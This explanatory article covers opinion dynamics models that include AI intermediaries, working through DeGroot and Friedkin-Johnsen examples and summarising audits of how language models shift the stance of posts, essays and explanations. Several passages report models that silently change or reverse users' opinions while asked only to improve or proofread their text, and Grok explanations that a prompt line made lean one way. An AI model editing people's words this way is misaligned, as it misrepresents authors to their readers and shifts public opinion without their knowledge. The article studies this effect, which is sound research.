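# Opinion dynamics models with AI intermediaries between people

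## How opinion models work and where an AI intermediary enters them

Opinion dynamics models describe mathematically how people's views change as they hear from one another. The classic models date from the 1950s to the 1990s and assume that people hear each other directly. Much communication now passes through software that rewrites, summarises or explains it, and in the last few years researchers have started to include that software in the models. They mostly want to know what happens to a population's average view if the software shifts what people say slightly in the same direction every time.

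*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is mildly in favour of AI in education and drafts the sentence "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user clicks an "Improve my post" button, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, returns a version that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI" and goes on to describe revolutionising education for every student. The user publishes this version because it is livelier than the draft. It is also a stronger endorsement than the user wrote, so readers overestimate the user's enthusiasm for AI in education.

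One edit like that hardly matters, but a platform offers all its users the same button, backed by the same model. Random distortions would mostly cancel out over millions of messages, but a bias in a consistent direction doesn't. Readers whose views have shifted slightly also write posts of their own, which the same model edits, so the effect might grow. It might not, because people have their own views and don't simply absorb what they read. Intuition isn't much help in deciding which will happen, which is why we calculate the effect.

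### Opinions, weights and rounds

Most of the models share a basic set-up. A person's opinion on one issue is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), though some models allow only the two end positions. A network records who hears whom. Each person divides their attention among the people they hear, including themselves. The share they give to someone is that person's influence weight, and the weights each person assigns sum to 1. In each round, everyone hears the current opinions of the people they attend to and then updates their own. Nobody joins or leaves the population.

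Representing an opinion as a single number loses a lot of information. For instance, it can't distinguish someone who is lukewarm from someone who is torn. But the simplification makes it possible to trace the effects of a small change in one message through the whole network.

The simplest update rule is averaging. A person's new opinion is the weighted average of the opinions they have just heard:

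xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. The rule is usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974 as a way for experts with different probability estimates to reach a shared one. The social psychologist John French had published a special case in 1956, in which people give equal weight to everyone they hear. French was more interested in power than in agreement, and wanted to measure how much one person's starting view affects the group's final view.

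Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, give a three-person version of French's model small enough to work by hand. We can call the people Ana, Omar and Ruth. Ana and Ruth never hear each other. Each gives half her attention to her own opinion and half to Omar's. Omar gives a third each to Ana, himself and Ruth. We can start their opinions at 0.1 for Ana, 0.3 for Omar and 0.8 for Ruth.

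In round one:

- Ana moves to (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2
- Omar moves to (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.4
- Ruth moves to (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55

Round two applies the same weights to the new numbers:

- Ana moves to (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3
- Omar moves to (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.55) / 3 ≈ 0.383
- Ruth moves to (0.4 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.475

In the second round, Ana rises to 0.3 because Omar had risen to 0.4, and Omar had risen because of Ruth. Ruth's view has therefore influenced Ana, although the two have never communicated directly. A distortion in one of Ruth's messages would also reach Ana through Omar.

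If the rounds continue, all three converge on about 0.386. That is slightly below the average of their starting opinions, 0.4, because Omar's starting opinion counts for more than the others'. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate the long-run influence of Ana, Omar and Ruth as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. To get a person's influence, multiply the influence of each person who listens to them, including themselves, by how closely that person listens, and add the results. Ana's influence is therefore half of her own plus a third of Omar's, which makes it two-thirds of Omar's. Ruth's is the same.

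Agreement of this kind is what the rule normally produces. As long as everyone keeps some weight on their own current opinion, opinions always settle down, and they settle on one common value if at least one person's view can reach everybody else, directly or through others. (Without the weight on oneself there are odd cases. Two people who each listen only to the other will swap opinions forever.)

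Real groups often keep disagreeing, so a model that predicts total agreement often doesn't match them. A common fix, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, gives each person some stubbornness, meaning a permanent attachment to their starting opinion.

### Four places for an AI

An AI can enter an opinion model by altering messages, joining as a participant, summarising what everybody thinks, or choosing who hears whom. These change different parts of the model's equation, though people tend to group them all under "the influence of AI".

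An AI intermediary can **alter a message**, as with the improved post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) adopts a definition of AI-mediated communication as interaction in which AI systems help to produce or transform human messages, and lists the short "smart reply" suggestions in email and messaging apps among the early examples. Tsirtsis and colleagues represent this mathematically as a rule f, the AI transformation. If Omar holds opinion x, his readers perceive f(x) and average it into their own views as if it were what Omar thinks. When f(x) = x for every x, the AI has no effect and the model is the same as the ordinary one.

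The best-known example of rewriting was on LinkedIn, which offered an AI tool for improving posts for more than two years. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in July that the company was replacing it with a proofreader that preserves the user's voice. The article also cites an analysis by Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, that flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. These figures suggest how much of the writing on one platform involves AI, but a detector can't show whether the AI changed anyone's stated opinion.

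An AI can also change how a reader understands a message by explaining it, even when the wording stays the same. X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that prompts the chatbot Grok to give three short bullet points of context. Wong (2024), in *Musk’s xAI to Roll Out New Free Version of Grok-2*, reported that X introduced a Grok button on posts across users' home timelines in December 2024. Social Media Today described an "explain this post" icon on every post and an "Enhance your post" option that X was working on for the window where people write posts. If that option reached users, X would have an AI assisting both the writer and the reader of the same message.

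Tsirtsis and colleagues use the same f for rewriting and explaining. That seems reasonable as a first step, but the two differ in ways that matter outside the model. Every reader sees a rewritten post in its altered form, usually without the original to compare it with. Only readers who ask for an explanation see one, and it appears right below the original. A given lean therefore probably does less damage in an explanation, although the people who need a post explained may be the ones who rely on the explanation.

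**Joining as an AI node.** The AI is an extra participant with its own opinion, and it leaves other people's messages unchanged. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) represents a language model this way, in a population where some people ignore it, some listen to both it and their neighbours, and some listen only to it. The closest real example is probably the @grok account on X, which users can call into a public conversation. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a dataset of 169,137 posts to study how people use Grok in such threads to explain posts, add context and check claims. Grok occupies two of the four places at once, because it is a participant when it answers under its own name in a thread and comes between a reader and an author when it explains the author's post to that reader.

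**Summarising everyone's views.** *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeGroot rule with an AI that learns from the whole population's beliefs and feeds a blend of them back to everyone.

**Choosing who hears whom.** A recommendation algorithm can change what people end up thinking without altering any message, because it changes the influence weights. If Ana's feed showed her Ruth's posts instead of Omar's, her opinion would move from 0.1 to 0.45 in the first round, rather than to 0.2. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, has published the code for one such algorithm, which runs the "For You" feed on X. The literature on these filters is large and much older than the work on language models. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) covers some models in which even a mild algorithmic bias determines whether a population ends in agreement, in coexisting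 camps or in polarisation.

Alteration is the main subject from here on. It is the newest of the four as a topic for modelling, and the only one in which the AI's contribution arrives under a friend's name. Someone who distrusts chatbots can scroll past a reply from @grok, but it's much harder to discount the part of a friend's post that the friend didn't write, particularly if nothing marks it. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that users would be unlikely to share an edit that contradicts their stance, so they catch big distortions but let through small ones that stay on their side of the issue.

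### What the AI adds in two rounds

The simplest transformation that Tsirtsis and colleagues study moves every opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards one point:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The neutral point ν (the Greek letter nu) is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The fraction 1 − m is the pull strength. With a neutral point of 0.9 and a pull strength of 4%, a message at 0.3 arrives as 0.96 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.324, a change few readers would notice.

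When that AI is placed between Ana, Omar and Ruth, it alters what they hear from one another, but each still knows their own opinion directly.

| | Start | Round 1, no AI | Round 1, with AI | Round 2, no AI | Round 2, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| Omar | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.412 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Ruth | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.562 | 0.475 | 0.497 |

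After one round, everyone's opinion is 0.012 higher than it would have been. After two rounds, the average gap is about 0.023. The gap grows even though the AI's bias stays the same, because people hold and repeat their slightly higher opinions from the first round, and the second pass through the AI adds a further push.

Two rounds are too few to show how long the gap keeps growing. That depends largely on whether the model includes anything that pulls people back towards their initial opinions, which the plain DeGroot rule does not.

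### One-off bias, long-run shift and amplification

To compare models, we need to separate what the AI does to a message from what then happens to it in the network, and three quantities are enough for this.

The **one-off bias** is the average change that the AI makes to the population's starting opinions in a single pass, before anybody influences anybody. For the transformation above it has a simple form, the pull strength times the distance from the population's average opinion to the neutral point:

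one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − average starting opinion)

The **long-run shift** is the difference in average opinion between a population with the AI and the same population without it, both measured after the same large number of rounds. Opinions can drift without any AI, as the trio's average did when it fell from 0.4 to 0.386. In a before-and-after comparison, that drift could be mistaken for the AI's effect or could hide it.

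The **amplification factor** is the long-run shift in opinion divided by the one-off bias. A factor of 1 means the population's opinions eventually shift by exactly as much as a single pass shifts its messages. Social influence has magnified the bias if the factor is above 1 and reduced it if the factor is below 1.

One-off bias depends on both the AI and the population, so the same AI can have a different bias in a different population. An AI with a neutral point of 0.9 pushes most populations upwards, but it would push a population that averages 0.95 down. If the neutral point equals the population's average, the AI raises the low opinions and lowers the high ones, and the two effects cancel. The one-off bias is then zero even though the AI is changing messages, and the amplification factor is undefined because calculating it means dividing by that bias. All three quantities are about averages,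 so they don't measure whether people have moved closer together or further apart.

### A test case

Published models differ in their networks, their starting opinions and the strength of their AI, so their main results are hard to compare. Using a single invented population avoids some of this difficulty. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measurements of any real platform or model. Audits of real systems find leanings that vary with the topic and the model.

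In the test case, 60% of people start at 0.25 (against) and 40% start at 0.75 (in favour). The average is 0.45, so the population leans slightly against. Every message passes through an AI that moves it 4% of the way towards 0.9. A message at 0.25 arrives as 0.276, a shift of 0.026. A message at 0.75 arrives as 0.756, a shift of only 0.006, because it was already closer to 0.9. Averaged over the population, the one-off bias is 0.04 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.018.

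A single pass therefore lifts the average from 0.45 to 0.468, which is still on the "against" side. If the average would have stayed at 0.45 without the AI, as it does under the DeGroot rule when everyone has equal influence, the long-run shift must be more than 0.05 to move the average past the midpoint. With an amplification factor above about 2.8, a bias too small to notice in any one message would be enough to do this.

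In models with only two positions, an AI can't move a message 4% of the way towards another position, so it flips some messages instead. In the binary test case, 60% of people are against and 40% are in favour. The AI passes on every "in favour" message correctly but changes 2% of "against" messages to "in favour", so the flip probability, p, is 0.02. On a scale where against is 0 and in favour is 1, the average starts at 0.40 and the one-off bias is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

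The two versions are similar but not equivalent. The binary version starts further from the midpoint and has a smaller one-off bias, so reversing its majority takes a factor of about 8.3 rather than 2.8, again assuming the average would otherwise have stayed the same. Flipping a message is also a cruder error than nudging it. An author would surely notice an edit that reversed their position, so the binary version fits a careless explanation or summary on the reader's side better than an "improve" button.

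## Audits of the bias that language models add to messages

In the test case, a single AI shifts every message slightly in the same direction. Users of a real platform may rely on several models, and the models' biases would partly cancel if they leaned in different directions. Researchers can test these assumptions fairly directly by giving a model something a person wrote, asking for a better version and comparing the two.

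Tsirtsis and colleagues audited nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). Eight of the nine have downloadable weights, and the other, gpt-5.6-luna, is proprietary. The human writing came from two collections whose texts were already labeled by stance. One contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web on eight topics, including gun control, the death penalty and, again, abortion, so the two cover 13 distinct topics. The models improved the Twitter posts and turned the web sentences into new posts.

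The requests were ones a user might type, such as "Improve the following post" or "Make the following post more engaging". The model also had a standing instruction to be clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", so any bias in the results appeared despite that instruction.

To measure the opinion in each post, the researchers built five text classifiers for each topic. Each uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 based on whether the post's list is closer to the average for human texts in favour or for those against. A post's opinion is the average of the five scores, with more accurate classifiers given more weight. The bias of an edit is the post's score after the edit minus its score before.

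The researchers ran three differently worded requests five times each on every post. The fifteen edits of a post aren't independent, so one odd post could distort a simple average. To address this, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average change while allowing for differences between posts and between wordings. They also sampled up to 200 posts from each side of a topic, so their averages describe a roughly even mix of opinion. A lopsided population would have a somewhat different one-off bias.

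### Which way the edits lean

On the Twitter posts, gemma-3-12b-it shifted opinions by a statistically significant amount on all six topics, towards "in favour" on five and against atheism on the sixth. The other models mostly shifted opinions in the same directions, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias. The results on the web sentences were similar, with shifts towards gun control and marijuana legalisation and away from the death penalty.

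Much of this bias looks like a left-wing lean, and some of it probably is. But gemma-3-12b-it favoured both Clinton and Trump, and religion over atheism, which doesn't fit a left-wing lean. A plausible explanation is that the models also tend to make messages warmer and more affirmative, which helps whichever side is praising something. For example, one user wrote that liberals "do not like that @realDonaldTrump is moving up in the polls". A Ministral model rewrote this as a post about a bright path forward, "built on our shared dreams, values, and victory", and the score rose from 0.71 to 0.98.

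The same tendency might explain the result for atheism. Several of the posts that count as "against atheism" express Christian faith, which is easier to make uplifting than blunt disbelief. One atheist wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", and gemma-3-12b-it returned a post in which his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today", which lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.11.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write a statement of its own opinion on each topic. The correlation between the opinion a model stated and the bias it added as an editor was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models stated favourable opinions, but their edits added bias against it. Much earlier research measured political bias by giving models questionnaires, and this result suggests that questionnaires are a poor guide to how a model edits.

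### Posts that changed sides

The analysis so far excludes every edited post that was on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original, because an author would be unlikely to share it. This removes many posts. The table gives the percentage of edits that changed sides, in each direction, for three of the nine models.

| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it: against → for | gemma-3-12b-it: for → against | Qwen3-32B: against → for | Qwen3-32B: for → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → for | gpt-5.6-luna: for → against |
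|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61 | 0.4 | 36 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Climate change | 57 | 6 | 29 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Gun control | 32 | 0.2 | 15 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Abortion (Twitter) | 17 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 12 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Donald Trump | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Atheism | 1 | 19 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 22 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 11 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues show the average changes only in charts, so these rates are also the best guide to how the size of the bias varies by topic. The rates are most lopsided for feminism, climate change and gun control, while posts about Trump change sides at similar rates in both directions.

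All nine models reversed anti-feminist posts more often than feminist ones, and arguments for the death penalty more often than arguments against it. The size of the bias varied by model, with between 17% and 61% of anti-feminist posts coming out as feminist. The models did not all lean the same way on religion, where gpt-5.6-luna was an exception and reversed slightly more of the religious posts than of the atheist ones.

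Some reversals look like failures to recognise sarcasm. One climate sceptic wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model treated the alarm as sincere, wrote that "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer" and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. Other reversals are easier to miss. A user asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president, and Qwen3-32B changed the question to whether we are ready "to embrace the power of experience".

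Reversals mostly go in the same direction as the milder bias, so leaving them out makes the models look less biased than they are. The overall pattern holds when the researchers include them. Whether reversals belong in an opinion model depends on how many of them people would publish. The binary test case has a flip probability of 2%. If everyone used gpt-5.6-luna and discarded nine out of ten reversed anti-feminist posts, the flip probability would still be about 1.9%. On a topic like Trump, with few reversals and no strong direction, 2% in one direction would be too high.

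The averaging models work for any pull strength, so their mathematics doesn't require the bias to be weak. The assumption of weakness matters because authors would notice and reject a strong bias. In the test case, no message moves by more than 0.036, whereas the Trump post above moved by 0.27 without changing sides. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the bias, so typical edits are presumably smaller. Still, the bias doesn't seem uniformly weak, because some edits barely change a post and others replace its message.

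### How far to trust the scores

On human writing, the combined classifiers identify the correct stance 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the topic. Their accuracy is lowest on feminism and gun control, two of the topics with the most lopsided reversals. The researchers used only human posts that the classifiers had classified correctly, but they couldn't filter the edited versions this way because nobody had labelled them. A classifier that associates upbeat language with feminism could easily mistake a cheerful anti-feminist post for a feminist one.

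Random error can't explain the pattern, because it would reverse posts in both directions, but only about 1% of feminist posts came out as anti-feminist. An error that favours one side could explain part of it. Having people read the edited posts would show how much, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend this for future work.

The scores were checked by telling gemma-3-12b-it that it held particular political views, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and repeating the audit. As the instructions became more conservative, the bias on abortion weakened and then reversed, and the biases on Clinton and Trump moved in opposite directions. A score that measured only cheerfulness wouldn't change this way. The check shows that the scores respond to real political changes, but not that a score of zero means a neutral edit. The direction of a large bias is therefore more reliable than its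 exact size.

The posts are also about ten years old, written when Clinton and Trump were running against each other and before the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. The training data of models built since then includes a decade of further argument, and perhaps these posts. People may also write differently now, so a current post might give the model more or less information. Newer posts probably wouldn't remove the bias altogether, but they could change the percentages a lot.

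The audit's largest gap is that it included no users, so it could not measure how often real authors would reject an edit, fix it or ask for another.

### Essays, writing requests and peer reviews

Measurements on longer texts help show whether the bias is limited to short posts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the revisions.

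The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly, in various directions. The three models changed it more, and all moved the essays in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The passage still concludes that America isn't ready for self-driving cars.

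Abdulhai and colleagues measured these changes with embeddings, which pick up style as well as opinion. The shared direction could therefore be partly due to all three models writing in the same formal way. The researchers based their claim that the essays drifted towards support for self-driving cars on reading examples, which is weaker evidence than the scores in the editing audit.

They also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among people who had none. Participants chose how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have used it more. The heavy users thought their essays sounded less like them but were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else. That suggests authors will often accept text that isn't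 quite what they would have written, though an essay for a study is less personal than a post under one's own name.

The largest measurement, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), covers writing from scratch. The researchers extracted 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real requests to chatbots. They combined each template with a neutral, a positive and a negative wording of each issue to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran about a quarter of these on eight models that were current in November 2024, and used one of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, to classify the stance of each response.

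When the wording was neutral, each model took one stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. Its usual stance was neutral on 69 of these, such as the ethics of abortion, and clearly positive or negative on the other 111. Those 111 include issues on which nearly everyone agrees, such as domestic violence, and contested ones, such as gender-inclusive language, which GPT-4o-mini consistently supported.

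The models also took very similar stances. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each pair of models took each stance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and the least similar pair averaged 0.02. The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was more positive or neutral than the rest. On 17 of 20 issues with data on US voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

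The results most relevant to an AI intermediary come from prompts that asked for a particular side, which models usually followed. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts for 167 issues when asked to, and consistently negative ones for 197. But it often hedged by mentioning the other side, and did so consistently on 77 of the positively worded issues and 86 of the negatively worded ones. The more favourable a model was to something by default, the harder it was to get a purely negative text about it.

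Hedging of this kind pulls messages on both sides towards the middle, which corresponds to a neutral point near 0.5 in the linear transformation. The default stances would move that point to one side or the other, depending on the issue. The editing audit fits this picture less well, because editing made some posts more extreme. I take this to mean that no single neutral point will describe a model across tasks, let alone across topics.

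Peer reviews of scientific papers provide some evidence from real use, where people submitted what the AI wrote. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, each with one review that a detector classed as human and another it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average. More lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

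### Grok's explanations on X

There is less evidence on explanations. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" button, using the prompt that X published for it. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from the same Twitter collection, all still online and each from a different account. Grok, with web search, explained each post five times, in three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

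Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. Of those about pro-life posts, a majority supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers define support bias as the probability that Grok backs a pro-life post minus the probability that it backs a pro-choice one, and estimate it at 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Opposition bias, the matching figure for contradicting posts, is 0.04.

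X's prompt contains four guidelines for a good response, so the researchers removed them one at a time. One tells Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang, roughly meaning unafraid of controversy.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. None of the other guidelines significantly increased both biases. The one that asks for scientific studies and data, for example, led to fewer neutral claims but more claims on both sides.

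This audit is small and covers one topic, with old posts and a language model as the judge. The interval is wide, and a bias that isn't significant with 78 posts might still exist. The comparison between guidelines is more convincing than the exact figures, because it uses the same posts and judge for every guideline.

On abortion, the editing models leaned pro-choice and Grok's explanations leaned pro-life. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AI intermediaries don't all share one bias. Models seem to have similar leanings by default, and a platform can change them with a single sentence, intentionally or not.

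Grok's answers also differ from the linear transformation in that they supported posts more often than they opposed them, on both sides of the issue. Its explanations might therefore strengthen whatever impression a post already gives, whereas a pull towards one neutral point would weaken that impression for at least some posts. However, the audit counted claims and didn't measure how readers interpreted them.

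### How much online writing involves AI

In the test case, every message passes through the AI. If only a tenth of messages did, and their authors were otherwise typical, the one-off bias would fall from 0.018 to 0.0018. The share of adopters therefore matters about as much as the strength of the bias.

The best estimate of how common AI text is across the web comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes. About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was about 12% on the most central sites, as measured by links from other sites, and 27% on the least central.

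Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, put the share at only 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same web archive and open detector, but Bestvater and colleagues simply counted the pages it flagged. Restricting the sample to English shouldn't lower the figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Most of the gap probably comes from the correction for detector error and different thresholds. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, Bestvater and colleagues put the share at over a third.

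Web pages include shop listings and company sites, so they aren't a good proxy for conversation. Pangram's July count of about a million posts, the source of the LinkedIn figures in the previous section, found lower rates of AI-generated text in most discussion. Pangram classified 9% of posts on X and 3% on Reddit as fully AI-generated, among posts of 50 to 250 words, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 98% of the Reddit replies were human-written. The posts came from the feeds of people who had installed Pangram's detector and agreed to share their data, and those feeds may not be typical.

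Arguments about politics may involve even less AI. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 and found the lowest rates of machine-written comments in discussion communities. In the main politics forum, the rate peaked at 1.3%. They suggest that people who come to argue want to express their own views. Their method was deliberately conservative and AI use has grown much since, so the ranking of communities is more useful than the exact percentages.

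The share of LLM-assisted text can be very high in professional writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that it reached almost 90% of biomedical papers by the end of 2025. Social platforms are also making AI tools easier to access. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found built-in AI tools on 17 of 40 platforms, including Facebook, which offers a writing assistant for posts.

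On current evidence, the share of adopters in political discussion is probably well below the 60% that Tsirtsis and colleagues assume in much of their network simulation. However, the counts of posts probably underestimate adoption, because detectors can miss a light edit and the figures for short posts include only fully AI-generated text, whereas an "improve" button produces a mixture of human and AI text. The counts also exclude readers who ask an AI to explain a post, since that leaves no trace in the post.

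## Averaging models: what a small constant bias does over many rounds

The audits found that an AI's edits lean the same way on many topics, so the errors could add up instead of cancelling. Whether they do depends on what people do with an opinion between hearing it and passing it on. In averaging models the effect can be calculated exactly, and it ranges from almost nothing to the AI fully determining the outcome. This section starts by assuming that every message passes through the same AI. The numbers for the trio and the test case are new calculations, as are the formulas without a named author.

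### Without stubbornness

The simplest case is the DeGroot model with an AI that adds a constant, b, to every message. Everyone averages messages that are b too high, so everyone's new opinion is b higher than it would have been. The next round's messages start from that higher level, and the AI adds b again. If influence is balanced, meaning that each person receives as much attention in total as they give, the population's average rises by exactly b per round until opinions reach the end of the scale. With b = 0.018, the one-off bias in the test case, the average passes the midpoint in the third round and reaches 1 after about 31 rounds.

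A constant push can't be right near the ends of the scale, because a post that is already wholly in favour can't become more favourable. An alternative is a pull towards a neutral point ν that fades as opinions get close to it. In the DeGroot model, even this pull eventually brings everyone to ν, however far away they started. Each message arrives at m times its original distance from ν, where m is less than 1, and an average of messages can't be further from ν than the furthest message. So after each round, the largest distance from ν in the population is at most m times what it was before, whatever the network looks like.

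The strength of the pull therefore affects only how long this takes. The distance to ν halves in roughly 0.7/(1 − m) rounds, which is 17 rounds for a pull of 4%, 69 for 1% and about 690 for 0.1%. In the test case the average passes 0.5 in the third round, as with the constant push, but it stops at 0.9. (The model doesn't fix how many days a round lasts.)

The argument above assumes that the AI alters everything people take into account. But in the trio from the first section, Ana gives half her attention to her own opinion, which she knows without any AI. This only slows her movement, because the opinion she consults is her current one, which has already moved. The trio needs about 30 rounds, rather than 17, to close half of its distance to 0.9.

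All three people still end up at 0.9 if only Omar's or only Ruth's messages pass through the AI. Halving the distance takes about 60 rounds with only Omar's messages and about 120 with only Ruth's. Omar has more effect because both of the others listen to him.

One adopter is enough because moving Omar's messages 4% of the way to 0.9 has the same effect as adding an imaginary person who always holds the opinion 0.9. This person takes 4% of the attention that Ana and Ruth were giving to Omar. In one of Proskurnikov and Tempo's examples of a DeGroot model, four people start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the third listens to nobody else. The other three all end up at 0.6. In general, a person who never changes their opinion sets the final opinion of the whole group if their view can reach everyone, directly or through others, and nobody else is equally immovable.

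The result that any AI wins, however weak it is and however few people use it, is mathematically correct, but it depends on the AI being the only fixed thing in the model. With 1,000 people who all hear each other equally and a single adopter, the AI would need about 17,000 rounds to bring the population halfway to 0.9. If one other person holds the opinion 0.25 and never changes it, the rest settle at 0.275, because that person receives a full share of everyone's attention while the AI receives only 4% of the adopter's share.

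### The Friedkin-Johnsen rule

Researchers were worried about the DeGroot model's eagerness to agree long before anyone applied it to AI. The psychologist Robert Abelson found that a very wide class of models ended in total agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions that real communities show. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed an answer in 1990, which is to let people keep going back to where they started:

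xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

Person i's stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight that their starting opinion keeps in every round. The remaining weight, 1 − λᵢ, goes to the DeGroot average. If Ana has a stubbornness of 0.3, her opinion in round one is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17, instead of 0.2. In round 50 she still gives a weight of 0.3 to her original 0.1. Stubbornness therefore differs from the weight she gives her own current opinion, which can change from round to round.

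Proskurnikov and Tempo show that opinions under this rule settle as long as each person is at least slightly stubborn or hears, directly or through others, from someone who is. Each person ends with their own weighted average of the starting opinions, and these averages normally differ, so disagreement can last indefinitely.

The review *Opinion dynamics*, like Proskurnikov and Tempo, uses λ for people's susceptibility to others, so a stubbornness of 0.3 appears there as λ = 0.7. The review also treats the starting opinion as private and fixed, and the changing opinion as the one people express, so an AI could shift what a whole population says without changing what its members privately think. The equations are the same under either interpretation, so we can't tell from them whether an AI has changed what people think or only what they say.

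### The AI as an invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues put the AI transformation into this rule. When the transformation is the linear one, each person's new opinion has three ingredients:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ·xᵢ(0) + m(1 − λᵢ)·[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − m)(1 − λᵢ)·ν

With a stubbornness of 0.3 and a pull of 4%, 30% of a person's new opinion comes from their starting opinion, 67.2% from other people's current opinions, and 2.8% from the neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion ν that everyone listens to a little.

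An AI that alters messages linearly is therefore mathematically the same as an AI node that takes part in the conversation. An "improve" button with a pull of 4% has the same effect as a chatbot that always expresses the opinion ν and to which everybody gives 4% of the attention they give to others.

The long-run opinions follow from asking where each person's opinion ultimately comes from. Suppose for now that everyone has the same stubbornness, λ. In any round, a share λ of a person's opinion comes from their own starting opinion and a share (1 − λ)(1 − m) comes from the AI. The remainder comes from what other people thought one round earlier, and their opinions were made up in the same proportions. If we keep tracing the remainder back, less and less of it is left, until everything has come either from somebody's starting opinion or from the AI. The two sources contribute in the ratio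 λ to (1 − λ)(1 − m), so the AI's share of every final opinion is:

AI's share = (1 − λ)(1 − m) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

If influence is also balanced, everybody's starting opinion counts equally in the final average. That average is then a mixture of the starting average and ν, and the long-run shift is the AI's share times the distance between them. The one-off bias is 1 − m times the same distance. Dividing one by the other gives the amplification factor that Tsirtsis and colleagues prove:

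amplification factor = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

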